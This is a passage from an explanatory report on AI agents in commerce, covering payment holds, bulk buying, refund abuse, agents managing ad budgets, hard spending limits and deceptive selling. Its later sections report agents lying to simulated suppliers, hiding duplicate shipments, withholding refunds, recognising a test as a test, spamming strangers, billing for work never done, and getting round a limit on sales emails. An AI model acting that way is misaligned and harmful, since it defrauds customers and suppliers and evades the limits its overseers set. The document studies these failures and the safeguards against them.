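Delaying payments also causes problems when an agent is used for its speed. A cheap flight may sell out overnight, and an agent that pays a fraction of a cent for each piece of data could not work if every payment took a day. Holding only large payments and payments to new recipients avoids most of these problems.

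Banks often combine a hold on a payment with a warning, for example by asking whether someone has told the customer to make the transfer. The warning relies on the customer seeing it. An agent operating the online banking page may answer the question instead, and an agent that has accepted a forged invoice will probably give a reassuring answer. The bank should therefore send the warning to the customer's own phone.

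### Bulk buying and refund claims

Merchants need protection from agents as well. Resellers were using bots to buy up concert tickets and games consoles long before language models existed. Each bot followed a script written for a particular website and often failed when the site changed. An AI agent can navigate an unfamiliar online shop, so a reseller can target many small shops that nobody would have bothered to write a script for.

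A shop with 500 consoles might set a limit of two per customer. A reseller could still buy them all through 250 accounts without any single order breaking the rule. The shop can look for signs that one person is behind many orders, such as shared delivery addresses, recently opened accounts and repeated use of the same card. Virtual cards protect buyers from thieves, but they weaken the last check because every purchase comes with a new number.

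Identifying agents only partly solves the problem. Limiting each agent to two consoles would not make sense, since thousands of honest customers may use the same agent. The shop needs to apply the limit to each customer, and the customer recognition signatures in Visa's protocol could help with this. The shop can also remove the advantage of speed by taking entries for an hour and drawing the buyers at random, though the draw is fair only if each person can enter just once. It can also reserve stock at payment instead of when an item goes into the basket, so that agents cannot tie up stock without buying it. In the United States, the BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits people from getting around a ticket seller's purchase limits, but it does not cover consoles or shoes.

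Refund abuse depends on the cost of making a claim. Suppose a person spends fifteen minutes, which they value at $5, falsely claiming that a $20 parcel never arrived. Such claims are profitable on average only if more than a quarter of them succeed. If an agent can write and submit each claim for 10 cents, they are profitable if more than one in 200 succeeds. The agent can also adapt its story to each shop's refund policy, which makes the claims harder to recognise as copies.

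Shops can ask for the goods back before refunding, check the carrier's proof of delivery and track how often each customer claims. None of these checks works perfectly. A buyer who reports a missing parcel has nothing to return, and a fraudster with a new account has no history. If the shop uses its own agent to approve refunds, it also needs a limit on the daily total. An agent allowed to refund up to $20 without asking could pay out $10,000 on 500 false claims without exceeding its limit on any of them.

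More claims do not necessarily mean more fraud. Many people never ask for a refund when a parcel arrives late or a jacket loses a button, because it isn't worth the effort, but their agents may ask every time. A shop that treats a rise in claims as abuse could punish customers for using rights they always had.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks published a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One (United States), NatWest (Britain), ING (Netherlands), Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank (New Zealand). They argued that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

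The report sets out five principles: transparency, security, protection of privacy and data, consumer choice, and compatibility between platforms (summarised in Darth Sahara, *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, 2026). The banks want to know when an agent is involved in a transaction and how it makes its decisions. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after the payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026).

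The banks complain that some agents ask customers for their card details and type them straight into websites, a practice that scoped tokens are meant to replace. They also warn that other agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker safeguards, and they expect a surge in chargebacks and disputes for merchants.

The evidence in the press accounts is mostly about attitudes. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests", the banks write, and people worry that agents will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to fraudsters. NatWest's *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce* also studies what consumers and merchants think. In Mastercard's *Encoding trust*, most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly. These sources are good evidence that people are worried, but they do not measure losses.

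The banks' concern can be sincere, but they also have money at stake. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco describes the risk that customers who get used to paying through ChatGPT may stop opening their bank's app. Bain, another consultancy, suggests that protecting the customer experience might mean keeping some features out of other channels. Steering buyers away from cards would weaken their right to a chargeback and cost card issuers fees.

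The report says customers are enthusiastic about agents, and both ING and NatWest took part in Visa's live purchases, so the banks are not simply opposed to the technology. They are, however, joining a debate that others have been shaping for some time. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that payment companies and financial technology firms were already pressing ahead.

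Visa says in *Security and Trust* that blocking malicious bots protects a shop, but that the shop loses a sale if it blocks an authorised agent. The potential loss is growing. British retailer John Lewis told reporters in September that agents accounted for 2.5 per cent of searches, up from 0.3 per cent a year earlier. Mastercard argues that a shopper whose assistant has found the right bicycle should be able to pay for it with a card they already trust. AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta promote much the same convenience. They also benefit from it, because a service that completes the sale can show that its recommendation led to the purchase, as the consultant Richard Crone told American Banker.

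In October the dispute shifted from principles to agents' access to accounts. According to Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026), US banks had detected unvetted agents in customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that Royal Bank of Canada, which was not one of the six, decided to block outside personal agents from its online banking because of the fraud risk.

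That decision fits poorly with the six banks' principle of consumer choice, but there is a strong case for it when the agent uses the customer's own login. An agent with a one-time card for $120 can lose at most that amount, while one logged in to online banking may be able to see every account and send push payments, and the bank may not know that its customer isn't the one clicking. The payment companies' argument for access is much more convincing for tokens than for passwords. A bank that blocks agents from its website but accepts their tokens keeps most of the convenience and avoids the largest losses.

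## Agents in charge of advertising budgets

A payment token tied to an advertising platform does not stop a mistaken bill from that platform unless the token also has a low limit. The bill depends on decisions made in the ad account, where an agent with write access can do most of a human media buyer's work. Rijo describes how an agent on X can create and change campaigns, choose whom to target, write posts, pay to promote them and start the spending.

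Three things can go wrong even if nobody is trying to cheat:

- The agent overspends, for example by raising a budget too far or entering it in the wrong unit.
- The agent optimises the wrong measure, such as clicks when the business needs sales.
- The agent publishes a claim, image or offer that the business never approved.

### A budget with an extra zero

Suppose the lamp firm spends $50 a day on adverts, and its agent enters $500 by mistake. Confusing dollars with cents can do more damage. Software often handles money in a currency's smallest unit, so $50 becomes 5,000 cents. If the agent sends "5000" to a tool that expects dollars, the daily budget becomes $5,000. If it sends "50" to a tool that expects cents, the budget falls to 50 cents a day and the firm loses sales.

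The owner reads a daily report at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the platform spends all of Monday's new budget by midnight and spreads Tuesday's evenly over the day, by 9 a.m. the firm has paid for one full day and nine hours at the wrong budget. The excess is (budget entered − budget intended) × (1 + 9/24).

| Daily budget entered | Spent from 4 p.m. to 9 a.m. | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| $50, as intended | $35 | None |
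| $500 | $654 | $619 |
| $5,000 | $6,842 | $6,806 |

The real figures depend on the platform and the campaign. If the platform treats a daily budget as an average and may spend up to twice that amount on a busy day, the excess could roughly double. But a campaign aimed at lamp buyers in one town might never get enough clicks to spend $5,000.

The firm recovers part of the excess because some of the extra clicks lead to sales. If it earns $20 on each lamp before advertising and the extra $619 sells 20 lamps, it gets $400 back and loses $219.

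An automatic alert at 5 p.m. would have held the excess to about $56 in the tenfold case. But Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *HOBA*, a study of automated bidding at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, that one badly informed bid can use up a daily budget within minutes. An alert is a poor substitute for a cap because the money can be gone before the next hourly check.

### More clicks, fewer sales

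An agent can also waste money while staying within its budget. Suppose a firm spends $100 on each of two adverts. The first brings 200 clicks and two sales, and the second brings 50 clicks and five sales. An agent told to get cheap traffic will prefer the first, at 50 cents a click, to the second, at $2. If it spends the whole $200 on the first advert and the rates hold, the firm makes four sales instead of seven, but the agent can truthfully report that traffic has risen by 60 per cent.

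Telling the agent to maximise sales solves this only if it counts sales consistently. Many shops rely on the Meta Pixel, code on the shop's website that sends Meta data on what visitors do. From 12 November 2026, Meta counts more of a shop's sales by default, using information from the customer's device, according to Rijo's *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12* (2026). Suppose a shop spends $1,000 a week on adverts, and the Pixel records 40 sales the week before the change and 46 the week after. The cost per sale seems to fall from $25 to under $22, even if the shop sold the same amount in both weeks. The new count may well be more accurate, but an agent that compares the two weeks could raise the budget because of an improvement that never happened. Fake clicks can mislead the agent in a similar way.

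Even with sound data, agents make mistakes in analysing it. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AD-Bench*, tested ten models on 225 requests drawn from those that users had made on a working advertising platform. Because campaign data keeps changing, the researchers, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, recorded the steps that human experts took and repeated them at test time to get an up-to-date correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, with 76.9 per cent of its first answers correct:

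| Difficulty | Requests | Example | Correct at the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure | 31 | Yesterday's total cost across all accounts | 96.8% |
| Filter or compare | 111 | Growth in cost from one week to the next | 82.9% |
| Combine conditions and judge | 83 | Whether video and image adverts both exceed a target click rate | 61.4% |

At the middle level of difficulty, an owner who asks for one comparison a day would get about one wrong answer a week. On the hardest requests, no model scored above 63.9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

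Many of the errors would be hard for an owner to spot. The models often picked the right tool but gave it the wrong dates, campaigns or attribution window (the period after a click when a sale counts as the advert's result). Each step looked plausible on its own. In other cases, a model answered confidently from its assumptions without looking up the data.

DeepSeek-V4 got 55.4 per cent of the hardest requests right at the first attempt, and 73.5 per cent right at least once in three attempts. Repeating a request helps less than it seems to, because an owner with three different answers would still have to know which one was correct.

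Hu and colleagues only asked the models questions, so their results do not show how much money an agent would lose by acting on its own analysis. They also used one of the models they were testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the answers.

### Four agencies run by AI

In October 2026, Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and politics, gave four AI-run ad agencies $100 each per week in real money to win subscribers through Instagram (Bohrnsen, 2026, *Building a fully automated political ads agency*). Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini, the Chinese model Kimi and an OpenAI model each ran one agency. The experiment lasted four weeks, but the newsletter dropped Kimi after two because it did so badly.

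Each agency divided the work among roles. A "boss" read the newsletter's archive, commissioned adverts and decided how to split the budget. An "art director" checked the drafts against the articles, an "artist" made the images, and a "critic" asked for revisions. An "analyst" studied the results before the next round.

The agencies made 79 adverts, got over 27,000 views and won more than 100 subscribers. By the end, they were winning nearly three times as many subscribers a week as at the start, at less than half the cost per subscriber. Dropping the weakest agency may explain part of the fall in cost.

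The experiment was much less successful as an investment. The newsletter had told the agencies that a subscriber was worth about $1. If they spent their full budgets, they spent a total of $1,400, or up to $14 per subscriber. The weekly cap limited the loss but gave the agencies no reason to stop when results did not justify the spending.

Small budgets also make it hard for an agent to learn. In the first week, every agency split its $100 roughly evenly among three adverts. At $14 a subscriber, $33 buys two or three subscribers, which is too few to tell a better advert from a lucky one. Clicks are more common, but an agent that relies on them may optimise the wrong measure.

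Meta barred eight of the 79 adverts for breaking its policies. All eight had passed review by the agencies' own art directors and critics. Meta rejects adverts about social issues, elections or politics that lack a disclaimer, and adverts for a newsletter on AI and politics could easily break that rule. The eight may also have broken other rules, so the bans are not evidence that the agencies lied. A shop selling lamps would rarely run adverts covered by the political rules, so its share of barred adverts could be very different.

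A platform's reviewers enforce the platform's rules and cannot know whether a particular lamp from the lamp firm is safe in a bathroom. The adverts in the experiment cost about 14 cents each to make, so an agent can produce new claims much faster than the owner of a two-person firm can check them.

### When Meta's own tools change the advert

Meta's own AI tools alter adverts on Facebook and Instagram, so a business can find unapproved material in its adverts even if it has never connected an agent. Rijo's *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026) reports that the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its adverts that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into a generative AI feature. Exverus, an agency, said Meta's tools had added links, translated text and generated images from brands' own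 photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had switched the features on. The agency pulled live adverts to remove the changes.

Some of the results were plainly wrong. The outdoor retailer REI drew criticism for an Instagram advert that showed a bicycle with two handlebars, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in the feature that made the image. A marketer who had photographed a Valentine's Day campaign herself said the AI had garbled its text and distorted the products.

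Altered offers can cost a business money more directly than a strange picture can. The marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta may detect discounts on a shop's website and show them in its adverts, as Hutchinson reports in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (2026). This could happen in a copied advert even when the shop had turned promotions off in the original. The discounts were real, but a shop may want to keep an offer out of its adverts, for example to reward only people who already visit its site. Van der Hallen says shops can prevent this by changing a separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's tool for managing online sales.

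These accounts come from advertisers and agencies with complaints, so they do not show how often Meta's tools make such changes or how many advertisers are happy with them.

A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's terms already warn that AI can make mistakes and require advertisers to check what its AI produces. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a developer guide last updated in January 2025, also makes advertisers responsible for previewing AI-generated material before publishing it, and gives no warranty that the material is accurate.

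That rule is fair when an advertiser chooses a feature and sees the result before the advert runs. It makes much less sense when the change comes later. In Gray's *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (2026), Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing says Meta sometimes applied enhancements to adverts her agency had launched before the features existed. The agency could not have previewed those changes before launch.

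In October 2026, Meta proposed new terms for advertisers, which were due to take effect on 30 October and included a new section on AI features. The trade magazine Adweek read this section as making advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever those features create or change, including features that Meta itself turns on, according to Rijo's *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (2026). Advertisers would have agreed to the terms by continuing to advertise.

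Meta told Adweek that it was moving its existing terms on generative AI into its main advertising terms. If Adweek quotes both versions correctly, the new section would also have removed the condition that the terms apply to advertisers who "choose to use" the tools. Rijo could not check the quotes against Meta's own preview of the terms.

A week before the new terms were due to take effect on 30 October, Meta postponed them to 20 November, saying it needed time to explain the changes (Rijo, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*, 2026). Publishers and advertisers had complained to competition authorities that another part of the terms let Meta use their content for AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation (Hutchinson, *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, 2026). By 5 November Meta had postponed the update again without setting a new date, promising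 to "take our time to get this right" (Tameez, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, 2026).

The older advertising terms therefore remain in force, as Southern notes in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). The section on AI edits could return unchanged, since the objections that delayed the update were mainly about website content. In the meantime, advertisers have limited protection because Meta's existing terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the advertiser paid over the previous twelve months.

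### What the connectors prevent

The safest connector for a budget is one that cannot change it. Adform, an advertising technology company, gives agents 29 functions that only read data, and describes this as a deliberate choice. Platforms that allow changes need other safeguards, each of which catches some mistakes and misses others:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
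| New campaigns start paused | An accidental launch | A higher budget on a campaign that is already running |
| Confirmation before each change | An error that the user notices | An error that the user approves |
| Daily cap on the number of actions | An agent stuck in a loop | One very large change |
| Access to selected accounts only | Damage to other accounts | Any mistake in the selected accounts |
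| Change log | A mistake that someone looks for afterwards | Money spent before anyone looks |

X uses the first of these, but its agents can also activate campaigns, so the pause is a check only if the agent's software requires the user's approval first or the owner withholds the activation tool. The agent also has a tool for changing existing campaigns, so the extra zero in the lamp firm's budget would take effect without any pause.

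Meta offers app developers a connector that combines confirmations with daily caps. Its tools create apps and the business accounts that own them. They do not run adverts, but advertising connectors could use the same design. The four tools that change anything require confirmation each time, and an agent can make at most 15 requests a day to create an app (Rijo, *Meta's developer MCP gains six tools that let AI agents create apps*, 2026). One good reason to require confirmation is that one of the tools can grant an app privileges that the connector cannot revoke.

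A limit of 15 changes a day would do little to protect an advertising budget, because a single change can raise it from $50 to $5,000. An advertising connector also needs a spending limit. Confirmations depend on the user's attention, as Yan's experiment showed.

The number of accounts an agent can reach matters most at agencies. On X, an agent can open any account its user can, while Meta's developer connector lists only the business accounts the developer has given it access to. Suppose an agency has 30 clients, each with a budget of $200 a day, and its agent mistakenly multiplies a budget by ten. The agent would overspend by $1,800 a day if it had access to one client's account, and by $54,000 a day if it made the same mistake on all 30. Setting up a separate agent for each account takes longer, but it keeps a mistake with one client from spreading to the rest.

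Change logs are useful after something goes wrong if they show who made each change. On X, the agent signs in with its user's token and has no separate identity, so a log that recorded only the user's name could make the agent's mistake look like the user's. A business can avoid this by keeping its own record outside the model, with the time of each change, the old and new values, the tool the agent used and the instruction it was following. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that record, and its own summary of the day's work doesn't replace it.

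### Limits the model cannot change

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. HOBA, the bidding system that Wu and colleagues built at Kuaishou, shows how this can work in advertising. Its language model never places a bid itself:

1. Once an hour, the language model reads how the campaign is doing and proposes settings, such as the lowest and highest bids.
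2. Every two minutes, a smaller program chooses among five to ten bidding programs that the company has already trained and tested.
3. The chosen program bids in each auction, within the limits.

Ordinary code checks the model's settings before they are used in the auction. For example, the highest bid may not exceed three times the target cost per sale. If the settings are invalid, the model gets up to three more attempts. If those also fail, the system goes back to the last valid settings.

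The code then limits each bid twice. It first moves the bid into the range the model has set, then keeps it close to the previous bid, typically within 20 per cent. For example, if the highest permitted bid is $30, the last bid was $10 and a faulty program proposes $200, the first limit reduces the bid to $30 and the second reduces it to $12.

The business needs both limits. On its own, a 20 per cent limit on changes would allow a tenfold rise in 13 steps, which could happen quickly in a busy campaign. The fixed ceiling prevents that, and the limit on changes gives the system time to detect a problem.

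Because of the order in which the two limits are applied, bids can briefly exceed the maximum. Suppose the last bid was $30 and the model lowers the maximum to $15. The first limit reduces the next bid to $15, but the second raises it to $24. Bids stay above the new maximum for three auctions. Wu and colleagues write that every bid is guaranteed to respect the limits, but their own formula shows that this is not quite true. Applying the range last would fix the problem. In either order, bids stay within the outer ceiling of three times the target.

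Kuaishou tested HOBA on live campaigns in December 2025, first on 5 per cent of its adverts and then on 20 per cent. In the second stage, which covered 4,982 campaigns with a combined budget of $8.7 million, the share of spending in campaigns that met their cost target rose from 90.0 to 93.2 per cent. The value of the resulting sales and other conversions rose by 8.1 per cent. The test compared the whole new system with the whole old one, so it does not show how much the hard limits contributed.

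The remaining 6.8 per cent of spending was in campaigns that missed their target. Software can control a bid exactly, but the cost per sale also depends on whether people buy. HOBA also did worse in campaigns with fewer than three sales or other conversions a day, where it used a more cautious bidding program. Many small businesses' campaigns would be in that group.

Meta's engineers also found that one of their internal agents worked in demonstrations but began to make things up in real use. According to Rijo's article on Meta's AI edits, they replaced it with 14 specialised agents and a fixed program that assigns the work. Only one of the seven steps now uses a language model's reasoning, but about a third of the system's changes still need significant human correction.

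The lamp firm can apply the same principle without building a bidding system. A small program between the agent and the ad account could reject any daily budget above $75 and any increase of more than 20 per cent a day. A monthly limit on the card would be a second barrier. The owner has to set these limits where the agent cannot reach them.

Spending limits do not stop an agent from optimising for the wrong measure or publishing unapproved claims. To correct the measure, the owner can give the agent profit after returns, taken from the shop's own accounts, instead of the platform's count of sales. To control claims, the owner can let the agent choose freely among approved sentences and pictures, and review anything new before it runs. The platform can still edit an advert after the agent submits it. The owner has to turn off those editing features in the platform's settings and check the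 live adverts from time to time, since a later update may switch them on again.

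## Deceptive shops, listings and sales messages made by agents

Limiting an agent to approved sentences protects customers only if the shop's owner wants to tell them the truth. Some sellers want to deceive, and others give an agent a sales target and never read what it writes.

Deception in selling is a claim, an omission or a way of presenting an offer that is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that affects the decision to buy. US and EU consumer law both use roughly this test, and neither generally requires proof that the seller meant to mislead anyone. A deceptive listing is a product page or shop likely to mislead buyers about the goods, the price, the reviews or the seller, so an honest error can produce one. Sellers may exaggerate as long as no reasonable buyer would take the words as fact. The lamp firm's product page could contain all of these:

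| What the agent publishes | What the supplier's data sheet states | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "The loveliest lamp you will ever own" | Nothing relevant | Permitted exaggeration |
| "Made from high-quality materials" | Painted steel | A grey area, because some buyers will expect more than painted steel |
| "Suitable for bathrooms" | "Suitable for bathrooms", which is wrong | An error that still misleads buyers |
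| "Suitable for bathrooms" | "Dry rooms only" | A lie |
| A picture of the lamp beside a bath, and no mention of damp | "Dry rooms only" | Deception by omission |

Lies by language models are hard to distinguish from errors because the models often misremember figures. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from when it wrote the statement, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it avoids counting every error as a lie.

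A buyer who receives a rusty lamp may not care whether the listing was a mistake or a lie, but the remedies differ. Better product data prevents mistakes. If an operator orders the deception, only outsiders such as marketplaces and payment processors can stop it. An agent rewarded for sales may also deceive buyers without being told to, in which case an honest owner can change the agent's target, model or permissions.

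### Lies told for a better bank balance

Most evidence on agents deceiving unprompted comes from simulations. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, originally to test whether they could stay coherent over a long task, which they often could not. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent finds wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The agent is told that it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance.

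The suppliers and customers are simulated too, so nobody loses real money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three new models lied to suppliers in runs from September. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a competing wholesaler that its supplier charged $1.00. The wholesaler matched the invented price. In another run, the same model multiplied its real purchase prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

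GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

The agents harmed customers mainly by withholding refunds. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and Opus 5.5 refused some. Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games in which several agents competed, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In a review of its year quoted by Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. It had saved hundreds of dollars that way.

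Lying was not necessary for a good result:

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct towards suppliers, according to Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices that matched the real ones |

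The most and least successful models in the table were both honest, so differences in planning and bargaining skill probably matter more than lying. A lie can still help a given model, as it did with the soda price. Andon Labs saw a possible trade-off in May, when Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less (Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026)). But the next model Anthropic released, Claude Fable 5, told a supplier about a competing offer that did not exist (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*).

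These runs may not predict how the models would treat real people. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper that described it. The model took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. A model that believes no real people are affected might lie more freely than it would in a real shop, or it might behave better because it expects an examiner to read its emails.

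The way developers score such tests may hide the problem. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, lists seven other tests that put an agent in charge of a business and reports that they judge the agent mainly by its accumulated economic results. An unpaid refund improves that score, so a developer who chose models by it alone would favour agents that refuse refunds, unless the simulated customers could also buy elsewhere.

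### Training a model on what customers choose

In the vending simulations, the models' only incentive was a sentence in their instructions. A company can also retrain a model on messages that sold well, which changes how it writes from then on. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether this retraining makes sales pitches less truthful.

They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. The experiment had four steps:

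1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product.
2. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o mini, explained what they thought of the pitches and picked one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons.
4. The trained model competed with the untrained one on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked each pitch for claims that misrepresented the product description.

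The researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Even so, misrepresentation rose in every case:

| Model | Trained on | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% before, 1.43% after |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% before, 1.27% after |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% before, 2.41% after |
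| Llama | Winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% before, 2.60% after |

One product was a Garmin watch case whose description did not mention the material. The untrained model's pitch did not mention it either. After training on winning pitches, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training that included customers' reasons, it claimed that the case was silicone. The model invented the silicone claim, whereas "high-quality materials" falls in the grey area between exaggeration and deception.

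The best-known result pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Training on winning pitches alone produced the 6.3 per cent sales gain, and misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. These relative figures also make small changes look large. Across 1,024 products, the number of pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to at most 15 for Qwen, and from about 23 to 27 for Llama.

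The results also don't show that the false claims caused the extra sales. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57 per cent, but its sales barely rose. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of descriptions, and in 520 of 925 comparisons people preferred the one by the trained Llama model. This confirms that the training made the writing more persuasive, but people may have liked the style rather than the invented claims.

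Training could reward a lie in this design because the simulated customers never received the product and could not discover that the watch case wasn't silicone. Real customers return such products, but weeks after the sale. A shop that retrains its agent every night on the previous day's orders would reward the false claim long before the first complaint. As with advertising, the shop should count only sales that aren't returned, so it should wait until the return period ends before retraining on those orders.

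### Experiments with real people

In several of the best-known failures of agents selling to real customers, the customers took advantage of the agent. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold goods below cost. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. This could have cost people money, but the agent gained nothing from it, so it looks like an error rather than a lie.

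Newer models did better in a second phase later that year, but persuasion still worked on them. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal got an agent in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). By August 2025, agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in sales (Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025)). Customers in such offices are harder to cheat than strangers who see an advert, because many of them know how language models work and they can complain directly to the people in charge.

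In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. The agents sent 2,797 spam emails in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and wrote to them. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used Stripe invoices to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done.

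Nobody paid, and the agents made no revenue. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. Billing for work that was never done is a common form of fraud, and no one had told the agent to try it. A spending limit would not have helped, because the agent was requesting money rather than spending it.

In an earlier trial by the same company, GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours to grow a phone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent gained five users and no revenue, and that it lied and spammed.

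Clearer rules may prevent the worst of this. In early December 2026, Andon Labs published results for 15 real online businesses that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon created and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The results listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a combined loss of about $2,700. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by losing the least, although its five businesses sold nothing. A test with so few buyers can't show much about how agents treat customers over time, but it does suggest that agents could not yet make quick money honestly. Qwen 3.8 was in that situation when it began sending invoices.

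### Polsia

Polsia is a commercial platform whose agents create and run companies for paying users. A user can sign up without a business idea. An agent researches the user online, comes up with a business, names it, builds a web page, opens a mailbox and posts about the launch. If the user pays for more, the agents build the product and a checkout, run adverts on Meta's platforms and look for customers. Polsia raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million while its founder was its only employee, according to Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026).

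The founder, Ben Cera, gave figures in an interview available in May 2026 with the podcaster Andrew Warner, in *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?* They describe the platform's business, and nobody has audited them:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Companies on the platform | 8,791, a number Warner put forward and Cera did not dispute |
| Polsia's revenue | $10 million a year, calculated from the latest 30 days |
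| Cancellations | About 50% of users in the first month, and about 50% of the rest in the second |
| Companies that had earned at least $1 | 10% |
| Highest revenue Cera had seen at one company | $3,000 to $4,000 |

At those rates, only about a quarter of subscribers remain after two months, so the annual revenue figure depends on constantly signing up new ones. About 880 companies had earned any money. Cera argues that most new businesses earn nothing at first, whoever builds them, and says he isn't promising anyone easy money. Thousands of agents are therefore looking for a first sale on behalf of owners who may be about to cancel, which creates a strong incentive to exaggerate, although low earnings don't in themselves make the shops deceptive.

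Polsia's agents got round a limit on sales emails after a user asked for a way to do so. Agents then offered the workaround to other users because they shared a memory across companies. Any deception therefore came from both the first user and the agents. Cera deleted the shared memory and blocked the workarounds he had found. Every email now has a link that unsubscribes the recipient from marketing by all Polsia companies. He planned to stop sending unsolicited sales emails from Polsia's own web address, and was preparing software to check every company on the platform.

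The original limit was two such emails a day for each company, which Cera does not regard as spam. But across 8,791 companies, that would allow more than 17,000 emails a day. Polsia also limited each recipient to one message a day from all its companies combined, which protects recipients better.

Warner also asked about adverts in which AI-made people pose as satisfied users. Cera replied that such adverts are common in the industry, that Polsia works with Meta, and that he will comply with any rule against them. These adverts can mislead buyers even if every statement about the product is true, because the people recommending it have never used it.

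### Sellers who order the deception

Brands with human marketing staff use the same technique. A Guardian investigation, summarised in Wykop's *Śledztwo The Guardian. Marki tworzą fałszywe influencerki AI udające klientki*, describes adverts that present AI characters, including a bride in tears, as ordinary customers giving spontaneous opinions. Someone at each company chose to invent these customers, so a more honest model would help only if it refused the job. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-made performers in adverts.

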